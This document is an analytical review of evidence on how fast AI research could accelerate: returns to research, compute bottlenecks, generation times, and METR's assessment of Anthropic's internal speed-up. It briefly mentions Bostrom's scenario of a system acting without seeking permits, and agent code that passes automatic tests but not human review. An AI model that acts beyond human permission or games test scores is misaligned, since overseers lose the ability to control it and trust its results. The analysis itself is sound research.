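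Organisation did not cause all of the delay, though. Early motors were small, and steam remained cheaper for large factories until electricity supply improved. AI faces less of this kind of delay, since a company can release a new model to millions of people in a day. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in their guide but reply that release is only one step. They report that almost a year after release, less than 1% of ChatGPT's users used its "thinking" models on any given day. That figure also dates from 2025.

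A deeper difference is that AI might help organisations work out how to use it, which an electric motor couldn't do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes this as a central point of dispute over how quickly AI will spread. People who expect rapid change think that advanced systems could adapt themselves to each organisation, learn on the job and solve their own deployment problems. If so, adopting AI would avoid much of the reorganisation that took factories forty years. The review judges current evidence to be mixed, and today's productivity figures can't settle the dispute because the systems in question don't yet exist.

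### Can fast adopters go round slow ones?

Old factories built around shafts had the most to rebuild, while a new factory could start with the right layout. Likewise, a new firm could organise itself around AI and take customers from firms that were still deciding what to do about it. Second Thoughts raises this possibility, and also the possibility that firms could ignore the rules, as Uber did with taxi laws.

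This answers the weak-link argument only for steps that a firm controls. A new law firm can do without an old-fashioned approval process, but it files papers in the same courts as other firms, and a new drug company needs the same trials as its competitors. Uber shows that a firm can sometimes get past a legal limit, but taxi licensing is very different from drug approval or reactor safety. Even a successful workaround can be slow. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of Indian drug companies in the 1990s, which got round Western research bottlenecks by inventing much cheaper ways to make medicines but needed years of trial, regulatory work and adaptation to reshape the industry.

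Competition between countries may be more powerful, because governments make the rules. If one country let companies build robot factories without the usual permits, its rivals might feel they had to follow. Technologik complains that people dismiss courts, compliance and old computer systems by citing "competitive pressures", and pressure alone doesn't connect a power station to the grid. But the argument for slow adoption usually describes typical institutions. Goods and weapons cross borders, so for chip plants and armies the speed of the most permissive capable country could matter more than the average.

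The limits also depend partly on choice. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that people should keep control of AI systems, and that firms will want to because poorly controlled AI makes too many errors to be profitable. According to Second Thoughts, their whole essay rests on a prediction that AI won't quickly become general enough to break the pattern of past technologies, and on a choice by people not to give up supervision for speed. A firm that removes the human reviewer removes that limit, even if doing so is unwise.

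### Effects that need nobody's permission

The view works best for effects that depend on many people's consent, such as those on medical treatment, legal services, public administration, employment and total output. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Narayanan points out that forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades, although nobody has identified a skill at which radiologists beat AI.

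This view explains much less about effects that don't depend on adoption. Investors can change electricity prices and stock markets by funding data centres because of what they expect AI to do. A criminal can use AI to break into a bank's computers even if the bank hasn't adopted it, and a system like the one in Bostrom's scenario would act without seeking permits. Narayanan and Kapoor offer separate arguments for such cases. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, the argument about jobs rests on slow diffusion, while the answer to misuse is resilience, which means spreading defences across society so that no single failure is catastrophic. They say that a reader can accept one set of arguments and reject the other.

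Slow institutions can make AI misuse more dangerous. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that weak links delay AI's benefits but may bring its dangers forward, because an attacker has to break only one link to damage the whole chain. Improving a hospital with AI means changing how doctors, nurses, suppliers and insurers work. An attacker might be able to shut it down through one unpatched server, and a slow organisation takes longer to patch its servers.

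## Can AI research keep speeding up on fixed hardware?

Hospitals and regulators can slow the use of AI, but they have little control over research that a laboratory does on its own computers. The lab-first view therefore depends on whether that research can keep speeding up without more chips or staff. With both fixed, only better algorithms can speed it up, by making the AI systems that do the research more capable and letting the same chips run more copies of them. But researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work than the last, and much of that work is running experiments, which requires chips.

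### The returns to research

Economists weigh these forces using the returns to research effort, which is the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and a laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers each time efficiency doubles. If the returns are 1, each doubling of research supplies just enough new researchers to complete the next doubling in the same time, so progress keeps a steady pace. Progress speeds up if the returns are above 1 and slows down if they are below it. The returns differ from the exponent $r$ in the growth equation, but under these assumptions both pass 1 at the same point.

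Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued that the returns could be high enough for acceleration. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, cited central estimates of those returns between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research. They calculate that, at those levels, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation. They also estimate that once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs, one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least several million top researchers, compared with the thousands of researchers the companies now employ.

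The calculation assumes that AI already does all the research, that returns stay constant and that nothing else runs short. Most of the disagreement is about these assumptions.

### Following a gain round the loop

Cunningham and colleagues don't assume full automation. They ask what happens to a small improvement in algorithms as it passes through the research process, and break the answer into three elasticities:

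- The capability effect is how much AI capability rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1%.
- The research effect is how much effective research effort rises when capability rises by 1%.
- The return to research is how much algorithmic efficiency eventually rises when research effort rises by 1%, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.

Multiplying them gives the size of each improvement relative to the one before. If the product is 1.2, a 1% improvement leads to another of 1.2%, then 1.44%, and progress accelerates by itself. If the product is 0.6, the later gains shrink towards zero (0.6%, 0.36% and so on), but together with the original 1% they still add up to 2.5%. So a loop too weak to sustain an acceleration can still speed up progress a good deal.

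Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the return to research is about 1. In steady growth, this return equals the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. By a 2024 estimate, efficiency roughly tripled each year, and laboratories' staff and experimental compute also grew about threefold a year.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The index has risen about 6.5 points each time training compute grew 2.7-fold (a factor of $e$), and they assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. For the product to exceed 1, a one-point gain must raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

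Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers at all. In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a roughly fourfold gain in productivity from AI. That works out to an observed gain of about 9% a point, compounded, whereas 15% a point would have required roughly a tenfold gain. Even the fourfold figure is probably too high, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because faster staff work speeds up only part of the research.

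The conclusion is sensitive to the estimate of algorithmic progress, though. The table keeps everything else the same and changes only that number.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Research gain per index point needed for acceleration |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 13% |
| 10-fold | 7% |

The last row is plausible. Epoch AI's best guess, published in February 2026, is 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2-fold to 50-fold. At 10-fold, the observed 9% would already be enough. But the guess includes gains from better data and post-training, so a fair comparison would also have to count the growing effort that went into those, which would raise the threshold again.

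Averages can also hide a recent change. If the first eight index points had made research only 1.3 times as productive, each of the last eight would have raised productivity by 15%, right at the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been getting stronger. Two of them, writing for METR, describe the calibration as a loose first draft and say they can't rule out an extended, rapid acceleration. They consider the link from better models to faster algorithmic progress the least certain part of the loop.

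### Growth spurts

Even a product above 1 today wouldn't guarantee an explosion, because the elasticities can fall as progress continues. This is how Cunningham and colleagues' "growth spurts" end. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's compute tenfold reduces the total by 45%. A second tenfold cut saves only another 4.5% of the original total, even if the research is going as well as ever.

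Some processes also have a natural limit. For example, code that uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Other parts of training have improved by factors of thousands and may improve further.

Some evidence suggests that AI agents exhaust the easy gains quickly. METR researchers had an agent try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agent found improvements cheaply at first, but its results levelled off after a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements, at an estimated cost of $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed. The agent's result comes from a single run on a small model, and a better agent might get further. But it suggests that more computing time for today's agents is a poor substitute for better agents.

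### More AI researchers, or better ones

The returns calculation above treats these as the same thing, since it counts research in total units of work. Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI objects that this implies some number of first-year computing students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. His paper *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore divides research into many tasks, each of them essential. It defines capability as the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much work AI does per unit of compute on those tasks.

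For research to keep speeding up on fixed hardware, AI must become more efficient and learn new tasks, and it must do both quickly enough. If efficiency rises without limit but AI can do only half the tasks, people move to the other half and research runs at most about six times faster, using Tadepalli's central estimate of how easily one task can make up for another. Efficiency gains also matter because they have the same effect as adding AI researchers. Without them, the laboratory's chips supply a fixed amount of AI work, which it has to spread over more and more tasks as AI learns them. The total amount of work then stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find.

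This gives two returns, and a software intelligence explosion needs both to exceed 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research effort about 2.4-fold (0.92 and 0.86 in natural logarithms), which gives a return of 1.07.

Capability returns are harder to estimate because nobody outside the companies has a full list of research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks a model completes in half its attempts, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more compute. He estimates from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before.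 This implies capability returns of 3.45.

He then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates.

| | Central estimate | 95% range | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both at once | | | 49% |

The 49% is the share of simulations that end in an explosion when the inputs span the published evidence, which comes from past AI development. Tadepalli warns that it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that the return on efficiency is the lower of the two in 80% of the simulations, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

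The rate of efficiency progress is also the main source of uncertainty. Learning it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion happens in the model, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together. An explosion happens in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency progress and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. The underlying estimates differ widely. One, based on falling prices for running open models, gives efficiency returns of about 1.36 when used alone. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at every size of model, gives about 0.1.

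The capability estimate is less secure than it looks. It assumes that research tasks have the same spread of lengths as METR's software tasks, and that an AI that can do long tasks can do all shorter ones. But a research decision that takes a good scientist ten minutes may be harder to automate than a week of programming. Tadepalli's model may also be too pessimistic in some respects, because it leaves out full automation of research and counts superhuman judgement about what to try only as extra efficiency. Sceptics worry most that it leaves out experimental compute.

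### Can thinking replace experiments?

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea in AI works until they train a model with it. If the number of chips is fixed, a million AIs doing research may spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish. Whether this would stop an intelligence explosion depends on how well extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) sets out the objection with the same kind of formula that economists use for weak links. Here the formula has two inputs, cognitive labour and compute, and $\sigma$ again measures how easily more of one makes up for less of the other. If the inputs have equal weights and compute stays fixed, the pace of research compared with today's is as follows.

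| $\sigma$ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

When $\sigma$ is 0.83, progress can reach at most about 30 times today's pace, however many AI researchers there are and however clever they become. A laboratory couldn't sustain that pace with the same number of experiments, because ideas would keep getting harder to find.

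In an earlier post quoted by Forethought, Epoch AI made the opposing case that if labour and experiments are complements, a software-driven acceleration lasts only until compute runs short. Nobody had a good estimate of $\sigma$ for AI research, so Epoch AI pointed to a study of labour and capital in American manufacturing that had found 0.7. It concluded that an acceleration would end before software became ten times more efficient. Forethought calculates that a $\sigma$ of 0.7 would limit the pace to about six times today's.

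Forethought rejects manufacturing as a guide. Economists usually estimate $\sigma$ from data in which the ratio of workers to machines varies about twofold, whereas an explosion would change the ratio of labour to compute many thousandfold. The estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone in their company were as good as its best employee. Forethought also finds the low ceilings implausible, since abundant researchers could optimise every part of the process, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. This last argument is a judgement about the point in dispute, so a sceptic could simply judge that the ceiling is low.

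The strongest argument that AI research can keep speeding up on fixed hardware is that the number of experiments isn't fixed. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a 2025 article by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, shows how much this matters. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research and labour one-third, doubling AI labour alone raises research effort by only 26%. The returns to research fall about threefold, from above 1 to well below it. But when algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can also run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, and the threefold cut disappears.

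A sceptic can object that the experiments that matter are those close to the size of the biggest models, and efficiency doesn't provide more of those if the biggest models keep using all the chips available. Forethought answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though training runs grew faster than the supply of chips, which shrank the world's capacity for such experiments.

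Since 2025, steady algorithmic progress has become weaker evidence that AI research can do without large experiments. Epoch AI's February 2026 article describes a study that compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network. In small training runs, the transformer reached the same performance with 6.3 times less compute. In runs 30 times larger, it needed 26 times less. Tests at only the smaller size would have shown about a quarter of the advantage. The study attributes most of its measured gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023 to a few changes of this kind, whose benefits grow with scale. Much of the decade's "algorithmic progress" may therefore have come from larger training runs.

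The study extrapolates a long way, from experiments of up to about $10^{18}$ operations to frontier models at about $10^{23}$. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the past might be a poor guide because laboratories had ever more compute, so they looked for algorithms that made good use of it. A laboratory with fixed chips would have reason to look for algorithms that work well in small runs, as university researchers with small budgets already do. Henry Josephson, in a guest article for Epoch AI, identifies a crux of the dispute as whether the most important advances show up only in large runs. If they do, a laboratory can't find them with many small experiments.

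The direct evidence is inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated $\sigma$ from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They found that labour can readily replace compute in one version of their model, but can hardly replace it in the other, which assumes that experiments have to grow with the largest models. Chan and colleagues conclude that the available data would rule out a software explosion if the second version is right, and that nobody yet knows whether it is.

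Forethought estimated that $\sigma$ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1, which would make compute a problem late in an explosion but not early. The table is consistent with this for the early stage. Ten times the labour speeds up research by a factor of 2.4 if $\sigma$ is 0.71, and by only slightly more, 3.2, if $\sigma$ is 1. Forethought gave a 10–40% chance that software alone would multiply effective training compute by 100,000 in under a year despite the compute bottleneck. By February 2026, Epoch AI had also become less certain. It thought that earlier analyses had underestimated software progress, which makes an explosion more likely, and had ignored scale-dependent gains, which makes it less likely, but it couldn't tell which error was larger.

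### How long one turn takes

Even if compute isn't a constraint, a laboratory has to train, check and deploy a new model before that model can help with the next one. Toby Ord of Oxford University calls the length of this cycle the generation time. Equations such as $dA/dt = A^r$ leave out this delay, because in them each gain feeds back immediately.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this omission matters. Suppose the first turn takes 12 months, the next 6, the next 3, and so on. Infinitely many turns then fit into 24 months. If each turn adds even a small fixed amount to the AI's ability, its ability passes every finite level within that time. If every turn instead takes 12 months, only two fit into 24 months, and ability stays finite at every date, however much each turn adds. In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a similar process, in which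 AI researchers double the speed of computers and so take half as long over the next doubling.

The table shows how ability grows from a starting level of 1 if it doubles with every turn.

| Length of each turn | Month 12 | Month 24 | Month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 12 months | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Halves each time, but never below 3 months | 2 | 16 | 256 |
| Halves each time, but never below 1 month | 2 | 32 | 131,072 |
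| Halves each time without limit | 2 | infinite | |

Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to fall to zero. Some loops are quick, such as an agent rewriting the software around it, but they improve only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher and would soon stop producing gains. Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more, though more efficient training can shorten them, and a laboratory can improve an existing model through post-training in the meantime.

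Ord therefore expects any explosion to accelerate while AI shortens the turns, settle into fast exponential growth once they can't get much shorter, and eventually level off. This limit on turn length makes an explosion in the strict sense, where capability goes to infinity, less likely than the continuous equations imply, but it is less of an obstacle to an acceleration large enough to matter. In the table, ability stays finite with a three-month minimum turn, but after three years it is 32 times higher than with a constant 12-month turn. Ord points out that if AI research ran ten times faster, with no further acceleration, it would make a decade of progress every year.

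His result also limits what we can conclude from the other models. Whether capability would become infinite by some date depends on the loop's whole future course, including how short its turns can get, so an elasticity above 1 today is only partial evidence. For example, if monthly growth rates kept rising from 10% to 20% to 30% and so on, growth would clearly be accelerating, but capability would still be finite at every date.

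### Crossing the threshold before anyone notices

Mikhail Burtsev of the London Institute for Mathematical Sciences borrows an idea from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case on average. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a similar reproduction number for improvements in AI, which can be written as

$$R = \frac{\chi a}{h}$$

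Here $a$ is the recursive gain, meaning how much a small rise in AI capability would increase research productivity if nothing got in the way. The fraction of that gain that survives testing, integration and training to reach the next model is $\chi$, and $h$ is how quickly research gets harder as capability rises. If $a$ is 4, $\chi$ is 0.5 and $h$ is 1.6, then $R$ is 1.25, and small improvements grow from one development cycle to the next. If $R$ is below 1, they fade.

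This is close to Cunningham and colleagues' condition, but it separates how good the AI is from how well the laboratory uses it. A company could push $R$ above 1 without a better model, for instance by finding a faster way to check its agents' work. Burtsev concludes that the threshold needn't fall at any particular level of AI ability.

Crossing the threshold also doesn't have to show up in the speed of progress. In his basic model, more money, chips and staff make research faster without changing $R$, so a laboratory can improve very quickly while $R$ is below 1. Progress can also be slow when $R$ is just above 1, because each improvement produces only slightly more than itself and the acceleration starts near zero.

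An example with made-up numbers shows how slow this growth can be. Suppose a development cycle takes half a year and, without feedback, about 63% of a small gain would fade within a year. If $R$ is 1.1, the gain grows by about 6.5% a year and takes almost 11 years to double. If $R$ is 2, it doubles in about 16 months. Nobody watching only two or three generations of models could tell growth of 6.5% a year from ordinary variation. Cycle length also limits growth, as in Ord's account. However much research a laboratory does in each cycle, a gain can't grow by more than a factor of $R$ per cycle, or fourfold a year if $R$ is 2.

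In Burtsev's main model, $R$ eventually falls as research within one approach gets harder, until someone finds a new approach. A spell above 1 can be brief and still matter. In one of the scenarios, $R$ rises slightly above 1 and drops back well before AI reaches human level, yet human-level AI arrives after 13 years when it would otherwise have taken 24. Burtsev chose the 24 years to fall within the range of recent expert surveys, whose answers vary widely, and had no data for the strength of the feedback, so the dates mean little. The useful point is that a temporary acceleration could bring later events much closer without ever looking like an explosion. (A separate version of the model covers several laboratories that learn from one another.)

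### What would settle it

All these models compare the gains from the research loop with how fast research gets harder. In all of them the result can change, so a laboratory could cross the threshold and later fall back, or be below it today and cross it with its next AI model. The two attempts to calibrate a complete condition put the present fairly near the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues place it somewhat below, and Tadepalli places it almost at the threshold. Chan and colleagues also think that the gains from AI haven't reached the threshold but are probably approaching it.

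That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because the calibrations rely on overlapping data from years when staff and chips were both growing quickly. Such estimates can't easily separate the effect of better AI from the effect of extra chips, which matters here because the question is what happens when the number of chips stops growing. METR's 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled has the same problem, since the company was buying more chips at the time.

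Tadepalli would start by measuring efficiency progress, which is sensible within a model that leaves out experiments. Burtsev would track how much of each gain reaches the next model, and Ord would track generation times. But a precise figure for efficiency wouldn't resolve the widest disagreement, which is over experimental compute. The most useful measurement would be how much faster a laboratory's algorithms improve when it adds a great deal of AI labour but no chips. The laboratory would need to test the improvements on large models as well as small ones, because small runs can miss much of an algorithm's benefit.

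Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give teams randomly chosen amounts of research labour and compute. They note that it would be expensive, but less so with AI labour in place of human labour. OpenAI may already have rough data of this kind. In July 2026 the company reported that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If it also published its total research compute and how fast its algorithms improved before and after that growth, outsiders could estimate what the extra AI labour had achieved.

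An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their answers would help estimate the early stages of an acceleration but would be much less reliable for the later ones, because no manager has had a thousand times as many researchers sharing the same chips.

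## Do gains measured inside the labs show up outside them?

Estimates built on public data leave out models that a laboratory uses but hasn't released. In August 2026 Anthropic gave METR access to records on some of its unreleased models. METR's findings are the best public evidence on how fast a leading laboratory is improving its AI and how much of that improvement comes from AI. But they cover only one company and only tasks with checkable answers. Elsewhere, signs of a similar speed-up are common in software but scarce in most other work.

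### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is based on eleven weeks of work, from 12 August to 29 October. The work took about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR studied benchmark scores for unreleased models, training compute, headcount, staff surveys and spending on AI agents, and interviewed about 15 people. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it, and refused a few of its requests for data. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance.

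The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have climbed about 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's team also had evidence that it couldn't publish, and most of its members concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

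The interval understates the uncertainty in the estimate because it covers only the error in each model's score (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). When METR varied its assumption about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Including other developers' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR thinks this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

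The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October. Zvi notes that, on public models alone, one could argue for a single jump when the Mythos model appeared and an otherwise unchanged trend. The newer models stayed on the steeper line, which raised the estimate from roughly 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a one-off jump less likely.

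METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026, but thinks other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and the staff had no agreed figure for AI's share. Another researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and now they try far more ideas. In most of these accounts, AI was helping people do research. METR understood that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers described "signs of life".

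METR also looked for anything that might stop the acceleration within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of compute, data or new algorithmic ideas, and found nothing significant. This is evidence against the argument that friction inside the laboratories will soon flatten progress, but it is weak because METR's view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detail.

Readers can't check most of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive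 and could show rivals how to go faster. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgement more than it would like.

The company's own publications had lagged behind. In August Anthropic's public risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of 2. The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and allowed that the true figure might be higher, and METR worked out from one of its indicators that the acceleration was 1.97. The news site KSL reported METR's verdict that the public version understated the acceleration overall. (METR also thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.)

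### What eight times as much code is worth

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. It also reports that the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that lines of code measure quantity and that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is for jobs that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed repairs.

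Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher who notes that some of his colleagues disagree, tried to work out how much more research the extra code represents. In his simplest model, a researcher's output rises by

$$U = M^{\beta}$$

where $M$ is the increase in code and $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI. With $M$ at 8 and $\beta$ at a half, $U$ is about 2.8. The answer barely depends on how well extra code makes up for a shortage of other work, which Kwa measures with the same $\sigma$ that economists use for weak links.

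| $\sigma$ | Implied gain in code per hour | Implied share of time spent coding | Researcher's total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23-fold | 17% | 2.75-fold |
| 1 | 8-fold | 50% | 2.83-fold |
| 2 | 4.8-fold | 83% | 2.91-fold |

If code can't replace other work, researchers who code faster will spend less time coding. An eightfold rise in code then means that AI has made coding much faster, which frees plenty of time for other work. If code can replace other work, researchers will spend most of the day coding, and a much smaller speed-up explains the same rise. When the rise is close to eightfold, these differences nearly cancel, so both cases imply a similar overall gain in research.

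The estimate depends more on what the code is like. If AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, Kwa's figure falls to 2.3–2.7. In a 2025 METR trial, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the gain is roughly 1.8 to 2.1. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

The laboratory's research speeds up by less than its researchers do, because it also needs compute. Kwa borrows a rule of thumb from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which raises the researchers' gain to the power 0.55 to get the overall speed-up. By that rule, a 2.5-fold gain for researchers speeds up research about 1.7-fold, and doubling the pace of research would take a 3.5-fold gain. The AI Futures Project reached the same 1.7 from METR's assessment. The match is encouraging but rough, since Kwa's figure is for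 the second quarter, METR's is for October, and the exponent is a guess.

Staff put their own gains far higher. In informal Slack polls in October, they reported on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. By Greenblatt's rule, that would speed up research almost fourfold, about double what METR found. METR rightly treats the polls as very loose evidence. In its 2025 trial, developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Today's tools are much better and probably do speed developers up, but people may be no better at judging by how much.

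### Do the new figures change the earlier calibrations?

In July, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the software loop was somewhat below the threshold for acceleration. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, each point on the capability index has to make research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold, but the observed gain was about 9%.

METR's assessment suggests that algorithms are now improving faster than that. If scores rise 1.9 times as fast while training compute grows no faster than before, the extra progress must come from elsewhere, mainly better algorithms and data. The table shows how fast algorithmic efficiency would have to grow now, assuming that efficiency and compute had each been tripling every year and had contributed equally to the scores.

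| Speed of progress compared with before | Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency |
|---|---|
| Same | 3-fold |
| 1.4 times (all developers' models) | 7-fold |
| 1.9 times (METR's main estimate) | 22-fold |
| 3 times (top of METR's range) | 243-fold |

The last row is hard to believe, so either progress hasn't tripled or some of the rise in scores comes from training aimed at the kinds of task in the index.

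The newer data move the required gain from clearly above the observed 9% a point to somewhere around it. Putting the 22-fold figure into the July calculation cuts the required gain from 15% a point to about 5%, which would mean the loop is already strong enough if research effort still grew threefold a year. But METR thinks extra effort from AI is the main reason for the acceleration. If AI had also multiplied research effort by four over the year, effort would have grown twelvefold, and the required gain would be about 12%. The formula also assumes steady growth, which Anthropic no longer has.

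METR saw better numbers, Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, but couldn't publish them. Faster efficiency gains also make an explosion more likely in Tadepalli's model, but a benchmark index doesn't directly track the kind of efficiency he measures.

None of this shows what would happen on a fixed stock of chips. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but its finding doesn't cover the chips that run experiments and agents.

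### Two experiments with a fixed score

Anthropic also runs controlled tests of how well Claude does research. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

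The comparison between models is fair because the task stayed the same. As Anthropic points out, though, the multiple is little guide to real training runs, since it depends on how inefficient the starting code is. On NanoGPT, where programmers had already competed to remove inefficiencies, the gains of METR's agent soon levelled off. Experts have worked on frontier laboratories' training code for years, so it probably resembles NanoGPT more than the code in Anthropic's test.

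In the other experiment, Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score is the share closed of the gap between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of compute. They proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment, ran the tests and shared findings with one another.

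A normal working week for two people is about 80 hours, so the agents spent roughly ten times as long on the problem. That advantage is fair in one sense, because a laboratory can buy agent hours at about $22 each but can't easily hire good researchers. But people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and an agent with a clear score can keep trying until something works. The result also didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models, as a general method should have, so part of the 97% may come from a good fit to one experimental setup. A laboratory can use the small-model version only as a starting point for further work.

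Anthropic has tested judgement more directly, though on a narrower question. It took 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction, showed Claude only the work up to that point, and asked what to do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better. It picked Opus 4.5's suggestion 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026.

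The person had chosen badly in those cases. In 127 others, where the person had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. A researcher who handed over every decision would be handing over both kinds. If the two kinds were equally common, the judge would prefer the suggestions of a model with those scores about 42% of the time. The models did improve over the five months, but at these rates the researcher would still do better on average by keeping the decision and asking the model for a second opinion.

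### What a maintainer would accept

In all these experiments, a program or a model grades the results. People are often harder to satisfy. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, its series of rough research updates, that maintainers would not merge about half of the SWE-bench fixes that recent agents wrote and that passed the automatic tests. Reed's argument about SWE-bench relies on this result.

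Maintainers' rejection of passing fixes weakens claims about how good models are more than claims about how fast they improve. If maintainers reject half of the passing fixes every year, a benchmark score that doubles still means twice as many usable fixes. Rejections would hide a slowdown only if the rejection rate were rising, and the little evidence available suggests it is falling. METR (2025) ran an agent on real tasks from its developer trial and found that the code often passed every test but very rarely passed a manual review. By 2026, about half of the code that passed the tests also passed review. The two studies used different tasks and reviewers, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. METR also cautions that agents might do better with more prompting or with the feedback a human contributor would normally get from a reviewer.

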